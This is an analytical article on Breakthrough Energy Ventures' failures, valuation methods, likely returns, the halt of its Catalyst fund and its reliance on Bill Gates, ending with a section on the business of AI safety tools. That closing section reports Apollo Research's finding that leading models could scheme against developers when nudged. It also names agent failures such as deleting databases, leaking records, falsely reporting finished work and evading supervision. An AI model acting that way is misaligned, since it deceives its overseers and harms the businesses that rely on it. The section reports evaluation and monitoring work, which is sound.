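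None of the five companies failed because the basic science was wrong. That may be because BEV reviews technology carefully. It may also be because companies whose science fails tend to close before they are large enough for anyone to report on them. Time was a serious constraint for ESS and perhaps for Iron Ox. CubicPV and Motif were mainly short of customers at a price that covered their costs, and Our Next Energy was short of money.

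Iron Ox, Our Next Energy and CubicPV may have kept some value after the job cuts and cancelled factory listed in the table. Lists of BEV's failures also tend to include companies that Gates backed with his own money. Segalen, for example, counted the solar company Heliogen among BEV's bad investments because its shares had fallen from a split-adjusted $500 to $3. Gates was a well-known backer of Heliogen, but it is unclear whether BEV ever invested in it.

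### How a private fund records a loss

A fund values its stake in a listed company by multiplying its shares by the market price on the date of the accounts. If BEV still held ESS shares as the price fell, it had to report the lower value, whether or not its managers still believed in the battery.

For a private company, the managers have to estimate what a buyer would pay on that date. They usually start with the price in the latest funding round, then adjust it for what has happened since. Suppose a fund paid $10 million for 10% of a company, which valued the company at $100 million. Two years later the company has missed its main technical goal and has six months of cash left. The managers think there is a 25% chance that it can raise money at the old valuation and a 75% chance that it will have to sell its patents and equipment for $8 million. They therefore value the company at about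 $31 million (25% × $100 million + 75% × $8 million). The fund's 10% is worth $3.1 million, so they record a write-down of $6.9 million.

Managers who put the chance of a new round at 60% would value the same stake at $6.3 million. The auditor can ask them to justify their figure, but usually can't prove it wrong.

The fund's limited partners see these values in its regular reports, which they normally have to keep confidential. US law doesn't require a private venture fund to publish the value of each holding, and BEV doesn't do so voluntarily. The public usually learns of a write-down only when the company goes bankrupt, closes, or is reported to have raised money at a lower price.

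Other shareholders sometimes reveal more. US mutual funds have to publish the values they put on their holdings, including shares in private companies. The fund manager T. Rowe Price has invested in Form Energy, so if some of its mutual funds own the shares, their reports should show when they raise or lower their valuation of Form. BEV could still value Form differently.

### Why a list of reported failures is too short

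ESS and the four others make up less than 4% of the companies BEV has backed, while roughly half to two-thirds of early venture investments typically fail or lose money. BEV may choose better than most funds, but skill alone can't explain a gap this large.

Many failures never reach the news, because a company that has raised $3 million and employs eight people can close unnoticed. Others keep going for years with a few staff and a small research grant, though they have no realistic chance of repaying their investors. BEV's long horizon may make such companies more common, because the fund faces no deadline that would soon force it to sell its stakes.

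Some failures look like successes because they are announced as acquisitions. Suppose the company in the earlier example raises another $20 million from new investors, who insist on getting their money back before anyone else if the company is sold. A competitor then buys it for $25 million. The new investors take $20 million, which leaves $5 million for all the earlier ones. The first fund might get $1 million, a tenth of what it paid.

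There is also a bias in the other direction, because Gates's name attracts reporters. The press probably covers the collapse of a BEV company more thoroughly than that of a similar company with unknown backers. The extra coverage goes mainly to large companies like ESS and Motif, and much less to those that close soon after their first funding round.

A fairer count would check every company BEV has backed, including those that have disappeared from its website. Gaddy and colleagues treat a company as failed after three years without new funding. That rule would identify many failures that were never announced, but it would also count a healthy company that had begun to support itself from sales.

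## What is known about the fund's returns

BEV has not published an internal rate of return (IRR) for any of its funds, nor either of the two simpler ratios, DPI (cash only) and TVPI (cash plus estimates). No pension fund, endowment or news report seems to have published any of these figures either. Without at least one of them, outsiders can't tell whether BEV's investors have made money. Even a complete list of its failures wouldn't show this, because one large success can pay for many losses.

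BEV intends to make money. In June 2019 David Rubenstein, a private equity investor who had put money into the first fund, asked Gates on stage whether he would get it back, according to the Economic Club of Washington, D.C.'s *Bill Gates Edited Transcript* (2019). Gates called the fund "one of the higher risk things" Rubenstein invested in, but said its managers ran it commercially and would probably have "a few significant successes". He added, "we do expect to make a profit out of that fund", but didn't say how large a profit or when.

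### Why money raised is not a return

Breakthrough Energy's 2026 letter to investors reports that BEV's more than 130 companies have raised about ten dollars for every dollar BEV invested. This is the closest the letter comes to a performance figure, as it gives no exits, write-downs or current values.

As in a stock market listing, the new money goes to the company, not BEV. The price the new investors pay is what matters to BEV, and the ten-to-one ratio doesn't include it.

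Suppose BEV pays $10 million for 20% of a company, and other investors later put in $100 million. If they value the company at $400 million before investing, it is worth $500 million afterwards, and BEV's stake shrinks to 16%, worth $80 million. If the company is struggling and they value it at only $25 million beforehand, they get 80% of it, and BEV's stake shrinks to 4%, worth $5 million. In both cases the company has raised ten dollars from other investors for every dollar BEV put in, but BEV has an eightfold gain on paper in the first case and has lost half its money in the second.

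The ratio is also an average, so a few companies like Form Energy could account for much of the total while dozens of others raised very little. The ratio does show that outside investors have been willing to back BEV's companies on a large scale, and most of the companies need that backing to survive. But ESS Tech and Motif FoodWorks each raised hundreds of millions of dollars and have since closed.

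### Where a figure might appear

BEV raised its first fund mainly from very rich individuals, who have no duty to publish their results. Public universities and pension funds in the United States often publish theirs, fund by fund. The University of California's *Private Equity Investments as of June 30, 2024* covers well over a hundred funds. None of them is BEV's, but a few are from The Engine, an MIT spinout that backs similar companies, and Khosla Ventures, whose founder, Vinod Khosla, was one of BEV's first directors.

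| Fund | First year | DPI | TVPI | IRR after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla Ventures Seed | 2009 | 0.21 | 1.53 | 3.8% |
| Khosla Ventures IV | 2011 | 3.04 | 4.43 | 23.1% |
| The Engine Fund I | 2017 | 0 | 2.19 | 20.8% |
| The Engine Fund II | 2020 | 0 | 0.95 | −3.0% |

The Engine's first fund started the year BEV made its first investment. Seven years later, the university's stake had more than doubled in value, but the fund had not yet paid out anything. The two Khosla funds started only two years apart and did very differently, so knowing who runs a fund evidently isn't enough to guess its return. The seed fund had returned 21 cents on the dollar after fifteen years, and most of its value was still in unsold shares.

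The University of California describes each IRR in a footnote as an interim estimate until the partnership has sold all its investments, which typically takes 10 to 14 years. If BEV's first fund runs for its full twenty years, its IRR will remain partly an estimate until about 2036.

Harvard's endowment invests with Breakthrough Energy, according to Harvard Magazine's *Climate-Solutions Investments Exceed 1 Percent of Endowment Assets* (2024), but the article doesn't give the return on that investment. All of Harvard's climate-solutions investments made up little more than 1% of its $50.7 billion endowment, so BEV's results would barely affect the endowment's overall return.

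The data company Preqin counts seven known investors in BEV's funds, including a public pension fund and an endowment, but shows their names only to subscribers. If the pension fund reports each holding separately, its accounts may already include a return for BEV. The European Investment Bank, BEV's partner in its European fund, is another possible source. An EU programme guarantees the bank's share, according to the bank's *Breakthrough Energy Ventures-Europe*. No return for the European fund seems to be public.

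BEV's silence about its returns is weak evidence about how well it has done. Publishing a good figure would help it raise money, because specialist climate funds are on track to raise less than $1 billion in 2026, down from more than $10 billion in 2021 (Rozmaryn, 2026, *Climate VC fundraising is on track for its worst year since 2015*). But private funds usually share their record confidentially with prospective investors, whether it is good or bad.

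### A fund of ten companies

A fund's reported returns can depend heavily on one estimate. In a made-up example, limited partners pay in $100 million, of which $20 million goes to fees and $8 million to each of ten companies. Some years later, five companies have failed, the managers have sold four, and they still hold the tenth, which they value at 15 times its cost.

| Companies | Outcome | Cost ($ million) | Cash received ($ million) | Estimated value ($ million) |
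|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Failed | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Sold at cost | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | Sold at 3 times cost | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | Unsold, valued at 15 times cost | 8 | 0 | 120 |
| **10** | | **80** | **48** | **120** |

On the $80 million invested in companies, TVPI is 2.1 and DPI is 0.6. The fund appears to have doubled its money, but 71% of the value is the managers' estimate of what a single company is worth. If they halve that estimate, TVPI falls to 1.35. A cut that large would not be extreme, since Fervo's market value fell by about half within months of its listing. If the company fails, TVPI falls to the 0.6 already distributed.

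These are gross figures, before fees and the managers' share of the profit. The limited partners care about the net figures, which subtract both. They paid in $100 million, and the fund is now worth $168 million. The managers are due 20% of the $68 million profit, which leaves the limited partners with about $154 million and a net TVPI of 1.54. If the estimate were halved, net TVPI would be 1.06. So a fund with a reported gross multiple of 2.1 could do little more than return its investors' money if one valuation is wrong. Its IRR is even less certain, because it also depends on how long the last company takes to sell.

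### What Cabot meant by "the inverse"

In the ten-company fund, the two best companies produce 86% of the value. Venture investors expect roughly this much concentration, so Cabot's claim on a 2023 slide that BEV had seen "the inverse" of the usual 20% rule needs explaining.

Cabot probably meant that most of BEV's companies were meeting their goals or raising money at higher prices, and that few had failed. He is unlikely to have meant literally that 80% of them were making the fund money, because BEV had sold few companies, if any.

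That was true of a very young portfolio. Gates told the Economic Club of Washington, D.C. in June 2019 that BEV had made 20 investments. By March 2023 it had more than 100 companies, so it had owned about four-fifths of them for less than four years. A startup can survive that long without proving much if it raises enough cash for two years and then persuades its existing investors to fund two more. Many of these companies also raised money during the 2021 boom, when investors paid high prices, and BEV's estimates would have reflected those prices.

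Still, failures usually come early in a venture fund's life, because a bad company can run out of cash in two years while a good one may take eight years to be sold. Few early failures are therefore a mildly good sign. But three of BEV's companies, Our Next Energy, CubicPV and Motif, ran into trouble within two years of Cabot's talk.

To earn a venture return, BEV needs a few companies to grow enormously. A low failure rate would not be enough. If only two companies in the made-up fund had failed and the other eight were each worth 1.5 times their cost, the gross TVPI would be 1.2, well below the 2.1 of the version in which half the companies failed. The fund would be worth $96 million, so limited partners who had paid in $100 million would have lost money even though 80% of the companies had gained value.

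BEV's leaders seem to agree. In 2019, Gates spoke of a few successes, and Guidero wrote in the 2026 letter to investors that "power-law outcomes require informed swings at ambitious problems". Cabot presented the matter as unsettled. His slide describes BEV as a test of the venture model for climate technology, and one of its questions is whether investing in neglected fields will improve returns.

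### How similar investments have done

The best public comparison is *Clean Tech Company Performance Statistics* from Cambridge Associates, a firm that advises endowments and other large investors. It covers 1,912 investments by 797 funds, with values to 31 December 2025. The table shows gross returns on early-stage investments, grouped by when a fund first invested in the company. The last column shows roughly what TVPI would be if the unsold holdings were worth half their estimated value, and is not part of the published statistics.

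| First investment | Gross IRR | DPI | TVPI | TVPI with estimates halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | −3.2% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 2010–2014 | 8.9% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 2015–2019 | 11.0% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 2020–2024 | 19.5% | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.85 |

The IRR rises steadily down the table and is highest for the newest group. That group's TVPI is about the same as that of the 2015–2019 group, and its IRR is higher mainly because less time has passed, so the rise doesn't show that investors have learned to pick better companies. The newest group has also returned almost no cash, and more than 90% of its value is an estimate. If the estimates were double the true value, its investors would be losing money.

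This kind of IRR treats the estimated value of unsold shares as if someone had paid it in cash on the last day of 2025. That hardly matters for the 2005–2009 group, which has little left to sell, but the newest group's IRR depends mostly on these estimates.

The estimates usually start from the price in a company's latest funding round, and investors who paid such prices have not done well. Late-stage clean technology investments first made in 2020–2024 had a gross IRR of 4.3% and a TVPI of 1.1. Not all of these investments were in the fund's companies, so the comparison is loose. But if the later investors overpaid, some of the early investors' gains will disappear when the next buyers offer less.

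The 2005–2009 figures also help to show whether investors in the first boom only needed to wait longer. Gaddy and colleagues counted many companies that were still alive in 2014 as worthless, so a more patient investor might have done better than they found. Eleven years later, funds had recovered 60 cents on the dollar from early-stage companies of that period and held shares worth perhaps another 10 cents, which is still a loss. The evidence isn't conclusive, because most of these funds had ten-year lives and may have sold slow companies cheaply to buyers who did better. But these figures make it hard to argue that more time would have been enough.

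Investments made in 2010–2014 did much better, and most of that gain is already in cash. Funds put $2.6 billion into early-stage companies in those years, compared with $6.2 billion in the previous five, so they may have been choosier or paid lower prices. BEV also started when clean technology was out of favour, but it no longer had that advantage by 2021, when it was investing its second fund.

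All these returns are gross. Cambridge Associates compared gross and net IRRs for 371 funds of several kinds and found a median gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Subtracting that gap from the 2015–2019 group's 11.0% leaves roughly 8% for limited partners. The gap for a particular fund depends on its fees and its profit, and BEV has published neither.

Returns also varied widely between technologies. Across all stages and years, the gross IRR was −7.0% for companies that make equipment or fuels for renewable power, −2.3% for advanced materials, and 28.9% for energy storage. BEV has invested heavily in both storage and new materials, so its result could differ greatly from the average. Cambridge Associates pools all the cash flows in a group to calculate one IRR, so a few big investments can dominate the figure, and it doesn't show how the typical fund did. The firm warns that the sector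 is young and that investors should be cautious about using the data to predict returns.

### Estimating BEV's returns from outside

Without other information, a reasonable first guess for the return on BEV's original fund is the average for early-stage investments made in 2015–2019, about 8% a year after fees. The later funds invested in most of their companies in 2020 or later, and it is too early to say much about those returns.

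Fervo is a reason to raise the guess, but the original fund's shares in it were worth only about $168 million in early October 2026, or about 17% of the $1 billion fund. The fund would need about six holdings of that size to return its investors' money. Form Energy, Commonwealth Fusion Systems and KoBold could be among them, but outsiders don't know how much of these companies BEV owns.

The original fund has probably paid out only a small part of what its investors put in. Most of its companies known to be doing well are still private. The fund most likely couldn't sell its Fervo shares until November 2026, and ESS went bankrupt that same month. A well-timed sale of QuantumScape shares in 2021 or unreported private sales could have produced a large payment.

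Prospective investors have seen more information than the public has, and some have invested. BEV III raised $839 million, which probably made it the largest climate fund of 2024 up to that summer, according to Utility Dive. New Private Markets reported that Gates had earlier said he would aim for $1 billion. BEV has not disclosed how much of the $839 million came from Gates, which makes the sum weaker evidence of outsiders' confidence. He supplied $250 million of the first fund, a quarter of the total, according to Rubenstein.

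BEV could settle part of the question by publishing the DPI of its first fund, which is the cash investors have received divided by the cash they have paid in. Because DPI involves no estimates, publishing it would not reveal what BEV thinks any private company is worth.

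## What the fund depends on: later investors, public policy and its founder

BEV's companies get most of their money from other investors, so BEV's returns depend heavily on those investors' decisions. The companies need financing for factories and power plants, and government policy often determines whether those plants can make money. Breakthrough Energy once had a separate fund to finance such plants, as well as teams that worked on policy. It closed the policy teams in 2025 and stopped the fund's new investments by February 2026.

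### Paying for the first full-size plant

The first phase of Cape Station, Fervo's geothermal plant in Utah, is about 100 megawatts. At Fervo's December 2025 estimate of $7,000 per kilowatt, that phase would cost roughly $700 million, more than half of BEV's second fund.

Even a much larger venture fund would have a reason not to pay for a power plant. A plant sells a limited amount of electricity at a contract price, so if all goes well its owners earn a steady income of perhaps 10% a year, too little to offset a venture fund's failed investments. Fervo's shares could gain much more because the company can go on to build dozens of plants. BEV's Select fund bought $25 million of those shares, less than 4% of the rough cost of the first phase.

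Pension funds, insurers and banks like steady income, and they finance many ordinary power plants. But they want a technology with a long operating record, a solid construction contract, a long-term buyer and a project large enough to take hundreds of millions of dollars. Mario Fernandez, who ran Breakthrough Energy's fund for first plants, listed these requirements on a podcast quoted in Latitude Media's *The project finance vacuum left by the Catalyst fund's demise*. A company can find a builder and a buyer before it has a commercial plant, but it can't show years of commercial operation.

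Lenders are especially cautious because they don't get a share of the profits if a project succeeds. Suppose a bank lends $100 million for a year to a plant that has a 20% chance of failing, and that the bank would recover only $30 million if it did. To earn 6% on average, the bank has to collect $125 million if the plant works, so it must charge 25% interest. If the plant had a 1% chance of failing, the rate would be just under 7%. A company that sells electricity or cement can't pay 25%, so most banks would refuse the loan.

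### What Catalyst did

Breakthrough Energy launched Catalyst in 2021 to finance these first plants with gifts and investments. Catalyst raised more than $1 billion, according to Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026), or about $1.5 billion, according to Latitude Media. Its funders included Microsoft, Bank of America, General Motors, American Airlines, the steelmaker ArcelorMittal and the BlackRock Foundation. Gates told the Wall Street Journal that "until you do the demonstration projects, you cannot get to a market driven price", as quoted in ImpactAlpha's *Business leaders rally to U.S. infrastructure bill to mobilize capital*.

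A grant can make a project attractive to ordinary investors. For example, a first plant might cost $200 million but earn only enough to justify an investment of $150 million, because the builders are still learning. A $50 million grant would cover the difference. Investors could then earn a normal return on the remaining $150 million if the plant works, and the second plant may be cheap enough to need no grant.

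Catalyst could also buy part of a project. It put $100 million into Fervo's Cape Station as preferred equity, which is paid after lenders but before ordinary owners. The money was useful because it came before Fervo listed on the stock market, but outsiders can't tell whether Fervo would have found it elsewhere.

In total, Catalyst backed ten startups and spent "high hundreds of millions of dollars", a spokesperson said in a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. They included Heirloom, which captures carbon dioxide from the air, and Rondo, which makes heat batteries for factories. Rondo received €75 million through a partnership between Catalyst and the European Union to build three projects in Europe. Catalyst had hoped to bring in about $15 billion of project finance, or ten to fifteen dollars for every dollar it raised, but Latitude Media expects it to fall short.

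### Why Catalyst stopped

In February 2026 Breakthrough Energy confirmed that Catalyst had stopped making new investments and laid off staff, including Fernandez. A smaller team would look after the existing projects. A spokesperson wouldn't say what would happen to the remaining money.

Two people told Axios that combining philanthropy with investment was hard to do and to expand, and that Catalyst had changed direction several times, which sometimes slowed it down. Part of the difficulty may be that donors and investors want different projects. A gift does the most good where nobody else will pay, while an investor prefers to own something that others also want to buy.

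Catalyst had also planned to work with the US Department of Energy's loan office, which had $40 billion available in 2021. Under President Trump, the department has renamed the loan programme Energy Dominance Financing and turned towards large, commercially proven systems, according to a newsletter by Guidero and Toone (2025). Such projects need Catalyst least. The department has also cancelled hundreds of awards worth billions of dollars, including some to companies Catalyst had funded, such as Heirloom.

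A cancelled grant can cost a company much more than the grant itself, because other investors may have counted on it. Sublime Systems, a maker of low-carbon cement, lost $87 million in federal money for its first large factory. In March 2026 it laid off two-thirds of its staff and said the loss had made it harder to raise the rest of the financing, according to Bloomberg's *Green Cement Startup Slashes Staff After Trump Cuts Support* (2026).

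Catalyst had its own funding and managers, so its retreat takes no money out of BEV, but it removes one of the few investors willing to pay for the next stage of BEV's companies. Lara Pierpoint, who directs charitable money into early climate projects at Prime Coalition, told Latitude Media that nothing had replaced it. She said some donors now hesitate to support young companies because they can't see who will pay for the first plant.

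BEV and other venture firms launched the All Aboard Coalition in September 2025 to help with this stage. It aimed to raise $300 million for its first investments, less than half the estimated cost of Cape Station's first phase.

### What the policy teams did for the companies

Breakthrough Energy closed its policy teams in the United States and Europe in March 2025. Heatmap's *The Bill Gates Era of Climate Giving Has Ended* reports that more than three dozen people lost their jobs, including the policy office's senior leaders, and that the budget for grants to other organisations had shrunk a month earlier. People familiar with Gates's thinking told New York Times reporter Gelles (2025) that Gates expected the US team to have little influence while Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. The team was also one of the most expensive parts of the organisation.

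That reasoning doesn't explain why Breakthrough Energy laid off all its staff in Europe, according to Energy Connects' *Bill Gates' Climate Group Lays Off US and Europe Policy Teams* (2025). Only months earlier, the group had described the European Commission as committed to its climate goals and eager to build more clean technology.

The policy office was central to the campaign for the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest US climate law, though Gates did some of the most important lobbying himself. He had been courting Joe Manchin, the senator whose vote the Democrats needed, since a dinner in 2019. When talks seemed to have failed in July 2022, he urged the Democrats' Senate leader to keep trying, according to *Bill Gates and the secret push to save Biden's climate bill*, a Bloomberg report in Accounting Today. Labour unions, economists and other senators also tried to persuade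 Manchin, and Gates said he didn't want to take credit.

The law let developers of hydrogen, carbon capture and advanced manufacturing projects collect their tax credits as cash, which mattered a lot to startups. A credit that only lowers a company's tax bill is worth little to a startup that has no profit and owes no tax. The startup could bring in a bank or another profitable investor to use such a credit, but that investor would want a share of the benefit. Most wind and solar developers didn't get the cash option, because Manchin wanted it for newer technologies.

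After the law passed, the US team helped companies apply for the money. The Department of Energy had $6 billion for projects that would cut industrial emissions. It received 400 proposals and chose 33, of which 12 had Breakthrough's backing, according to Breakthrough Energy's *Election Night for Climate Tech* (2024). The 12 included a cement plant by Brimstone and projects by Antora and Rondo. The team probably deserves some of the credit, but it's hard to say how much. Breakthrough Energy doesn't say how many of its companies applied, and companies that had already passed BEV's technical review were likely to be strong candidates anyway.

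BEV says it avoids companies that depend on permanent subsidies, but its companies can still need temporary ones. Low-carbon cement, for example, may cost up to three times as much as ordinary cement when it first reaches the market. Nobody knows how long a temporary subsidy will last. Gates told Heatmap in 2023 that if Trump repealed the climate law, companies would hesitate to make thirty-year investments even if Democrats later restored it, because policy would be against them "half the time". BEV's first fund, if it lasts twenty years, will run through five presidential terms.

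Congress still makes decisions that affect BEV's companies. In late 2026 the Senate passed a bill that could help several of them by speeding up permits for power lines and power plants. Breakthrough no longer has a policy office, so the companies have to lobby for themselves or rely on other groups. Josh Freed of Third Way, a think tank whose energy work Breakthrough helped to fund, expects the partners Breakthrough brought together to carry on.

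### Will general investors take over?

Venture funds that specialise in climate are on track to raise less than a tenth as much in 2026 as in 2021. Rozmaryn, who has worked with energy and climate companies for over 15 years, thinks this could be the best thing to happen to the field. He argues that general investors, stock markets and large customers now pay for the same technologies because they are useful, so nobody needs a fund with "climate" in its name. He quotes a partner at Earthshot Ventures who says 90% of the firm's companies also have general technology investors.

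Companies have done much better than funds. The table shows venture investment in climate companies, using figures from *Climate Tech VC Trends*, a PitchBook report (MacDonagh and Allaway, 2026). The average is the total divided by the number of deals.

| Period | Total ($ billion) | Deals | Average per deal ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 60.1 | 3,088 | 19 |
| 2023 | 51.0 | 3,320 | 15 |
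| 2025 | 43.3 | 2,261 | 19 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 14.3 | 538 | 27 |

The total for early 2026 was the highest for any quarter since 2023. Some of this money came from general investors. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the best-known technology investors, and Breakthrough Energy co-led a $140 million round for Heron Power, an electricity grid company.

But the number of deals fell by about a third between 2023 and 2025, and three deals made up 26% of the money invested in early 2026. Of those three companies, only Low Carbon Materials, which makes concrete additives, looks much like a typical BEV company. Investors can back the other two without betting on new science. Kraken sells software to utilities, and Cloover offers households heat pumps, insulation and solar panels.

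Rozmaryn concedes that early-stage companies, which BEV was set up to fund, feel the shortage most and that many still need government support. They also face more competition for investors. Climate companies' share of all venture investment fell from 10.6% in early 2025 to 4.3% a year later, although they raised more money, because investment in other fields, probably mainly AI, grew much faster. Stiffler (2026), in *Washington climate tech founders score funding as AI boom drains investor cash*, reports that a philanthropic programme stepped in to fund six young climate companies in Washington state.

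Rozmaryn's argument works well for companies like Fervo, which have customers and working technology, but a company three years away from a pilot plant has far fewer places to raise money. General investors may also leave quickly, as they did after the first clean technology boom. Many of them are now interested in clean power because data centres need electricity, so a fall in AI spending could hurt several of BEV's companies at once.

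### Relying on Bill Gates

Gates supplied a quarter of BEV's first fund. If he lost interest, the existing funds would have some protection, because limited partners normally commit their money in a binding contract, but nothing obliges him to invest in the next fund. He also helps in ways that no contract covers, such as attracting other investors, making introductions for companies and lobbying senators. He turned 70 in October 2025 and will be 81 when the first fund's twenty-year term ends.

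*Three tough truths about climate* (Gates, 2025), published on his seventieth birthday, worried many people who work on climate change. Gates rejected the "doomsday view" that warming will destroy civilisation. He argued that governments and donors should judge their work by how much it improves lives, and care less about near-term emissions goals. He wrote that poverty and disease are bigger threats than the climate to most people in poor countries.

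Worland (2025) wrote in Time that the essay and the policy cuts together looked to many like a dramatic pivot. Gelles reported in *Bill Gates says climate change 'will not lead to humanity's demise'* that Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, objected that Gates had set up a false choice between climate action and aid to the poor. In *How to Measure Climate Progress*, the economist Gernot Wagner called the essay a "Rorschach test" because readers could find support in it for almost any view.

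The essay was mostly good news for BEV. Its first recommendation was to drive the green premium to zero, which BEV's companies try to do. Gates said he was putting more of his own money into such efforts and called clean technology a fantastic investment. Those who relied on him for grants and lobbying had the most reason to worry.

Gates also said he would give any profits from these investments to the Gates Foundation, whose top priority is health and development in poor countries. Bloomberg had reported in 2022 that such profits would go back into his climate work. If the new plan holds, a big success at BEV won't automatically help pay for the next climate fund, though the foundation does spend on helping farmers adapt to warming.

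In his annual letter of January 2026, Gates argued more strongly that governments are needed. Without a large global carbon tax, he wrote, markets don't properly reward technologies that cut emissions. He called government policy in rich countries "still critical", because costs won't fall until new technologies reach a large scale. He also promised to put billions more into innovation and to invest and give "more than ever" to climate work (Pringle, 2026, *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*).

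That is hard to reconcile with Breakthrough Energy's recent cuts. It had closed its government policy teams ten months before the letter, and about five weeks after the letter it confirmed the halt at Catalyst, its main effort to help technologies reach a large scale. Gates could still be spending more in total, since his climate work also includes the nuclear company TerraPower and the foundation's $1.4 billion for farmers. He may also have concluded that lobbying was useless for the moment and that Catalyst was badly designed. In either case, he still thinks BEV's companies need help with policy and scale, but he now pays for less of it.

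BEV has fared better than the rest of Breakthrough Energy. It continues to invest, and Gates wrote in its April 2026 newsletter that he remained "as committed as ever to investing for the long haul". He has evidently been more willing to cut the parts of Breakthrough Energy that are not meant to earn a return. That is reassuring for BEV as long as it seems likely to make a profit.

### What BEV now says it is for

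Breakthrough Energy used to explain BEV mainly in terms of emissions, as in its 2023 account of the half-gigaton test. As late as 2024, a spokesperson said the third fund would back "climate innovations" in five sectors, according to GeekWire's *Bill Gates' Breakthrough Energy cuts climate policy team and partnership support*.

Guidero's 2026 letter to investors starts with the size of the markets for cement, steel, fertiliser and electricity. He describes BEV's work as backing companies in these basic industries "to deliver venture-scale returns". The letter doesn't use the words "climate" or "emissions" or mention the half-gigaton test. Guidero mentions decarbonisation once, as something that is getting cheaper. He also writes that BEV's focus areas "guide us, but they do not confine us", and that the fund will enter neighbouring fields where it has expertise and sees a way to compete on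 cost.

This could be the old aim reworded to suit new investors. BEV's more than 75 investors now include what Breakthrough Energy calls leading institutions. Pension fund and endowment managers usually have to seek good returns, so they need a financial reason to choose BEV. The Trump administration was also removing climate language from federal agencies, which gave any company hoping for government help a reason to avoid the word "climate". The letter also keeps BEV's old rule that clean products must eventually win on cost.

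Breakthrough's other publications support this reading. In a December 2025 newsletter, Guidero said the goal was to "build bigger, better companies to build better lives", but in the same issue Toone wrote about decarbonisation, estimating that there are now ways to eliminate roughly half of the world's emissions at no extra cost. In his October essay, Gates still described Breakthrough's "sole purpose" as speeding up clean energy innovation.

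However, the change may go beyond sounding more commercial, because the sentence about focus areas also loosens the limits on what BEV can invest in. Its managers could back a company that would make money but do little for the climate. Discussions at BEV's investor meeting in April 2026 ranged from batteries to fully reusable rockets, according to Breakthrough Energy. Rockets may count as transport, but it isn't obvious how they would cut emissions by half a gigaton a year. Breakthrough has also taken down a 2023 essay in which Gates stressed how urgently the world needed clean energy, though the removal may be unrelated.

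So far, the first reading fits better. Most of the companies Guidero praises in the letter, including Fervo, Form Energy and LuxWall, would have suited the BEV of 2018. If BEV starts to invest regularly in companies with little effect on emissions, or drops the half-gigaton test, the second reading will look right. BEV could help outsiders judge by publishing an estimate of how much each new investment could cut emissions.

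With a wider group of investors, BEV depends less on Gates and more on its results, although it hasn't disclosed how much of its money still comes from him. In October 2025 Gates said that 30 or 40 of roughly 150 startups had failed, NDTV reported. That is 20 to 27%, a low failure rate for venture capital but far more failures than made the news. The 150 may include companies from other Breakthrough programmes, since BEV itself counts just over 130.

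Investors who joined for venture-scale returns may eventually change what BEV does, even if Guidero only meant to change how he describes it. Its managers might have to choose between a carbon removal company that could make an enormous difference if governments agree to pay for it and a battery company that already has orders from data centres. Gates and his friends could decide that the carbon removal company was worth the risk, but a pension fund manager would have good reason to ask why BEV hadn't picked the battery company.

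## Who buys AI safety tools and who invests in them

Investors in AI safety tools face a similar choice. Customers already pay for products that make AI systems more secure or reliable. An independent test of whether a system could cause a catastrophe is harder to sell, because most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer.

### What the companies sell

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, and even its developers don't know what most of them do. Goodfire's software looks for internal patterns that accompany a particular behaviour, such as inventing facts, so that engineers can watch for the pattern or train the model to behave differently. The company used this approach to cut one language model's invented facts by half, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing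 AI*. It also found a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease by using its tools on a biological model from the company Prima Mente.

Apollo Research evaluates whether models scheme, meaning they secretly work against their developers or users. It might give a model a goal, put the model in a situation where deception would help, and see what it does. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports that several of the six leading models it tested in 2024 could scheme if strongly nudged to pursue a goal. In July 2026 Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for deception and sabotage.

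Apollo's second product, Watcher, monitors coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. An evaluation usually takes place before a model's release, but a monitor keeps running while customers use the agent, so it is easier to sell as a subscription.

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how useful AI models would be to hackers and helps developers design defences. According to Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that invested in Irregular, OpenAI cites the company's evaluations in the safety documents for several models, and Anthropic and the UK government use its method for assessing cybersecurity risks. Gray Swan does similar work, attacking models to find their weaknesses.

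The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers insurance, audits and certificates for AI agents. Its customers are mainly companies that need to reassure the businesses they sell agents to. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC's policies cover losses of up to $50 million and that established insurers back them.

| Company | Product | Known users or partners | Money raised |
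|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Interpretability software | Microsoft, Mayo Clinic, Arc Institute, OpenAI | At least $200 million |
| Apollo Research | Evaluations and agent monitoring | OpenAI, Anthropic | A seed round of undisclosed size |
| Irregular | Security testing | OpenAI, Anthropic, UK government | $80 million by September 2025 |
| AIUC | Insurance, audit and certification | Companies that sell AI agents | $15 million by July 2025, perhaps $40 million by September 2026 |

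The higher figure for AIUC comes from *AIUC $40m* (2026) by the consultant Mark Neely, which cites a podcast with one of the founders. The table doesn't show how much any of the companies earns. A startup may call an organisation a partner without charging it, and an AI developer may use a testing method without paying for it.

### Who pays

A few AI developers are the most obvious customers, since they train the models that could do the most damage. OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4. OpenAI says the tests for GPT-5 covered scheming, hacking, planning laboratory work and acting alone for long periods.

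Selling only to these developers limits how much a company can grow. Suppose an evaluator charges eight developers $3 million a year each, or $24 million in total. If a buyer pays ten times annual revenue, the company is worth $240 million. An investor who bought in when it was worth $30 million gets back eight times the investment, before dilution. A monitoring company that charges 5,000 businesses $60,000 a year each has revenue of $300 million, and the same assumptions give a hundredfold return. Venture investors will prefer the monitoring company even if the evaluator does more to prevent a disaster.

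Apollo's plans fit this reasoning. It is starting with companies that build or use the most advanced agents and intends to adapt its tools for a broader market later (Apollo Research, 2026). It expects safety for advanced AI to become a large market and says it wants to help shape that market.

Businesses that use AI agents could supply most of this broader demand. They worry, for example, about agents that delete databases, leak customer records or falsely report that they have finished a job. A monitor that catches these failures might also catch an agent that is deliberately evading supervision. Apollo is relying on this overlap, and says it chooses problems whose solutions should carry over to much more capable AI systems.

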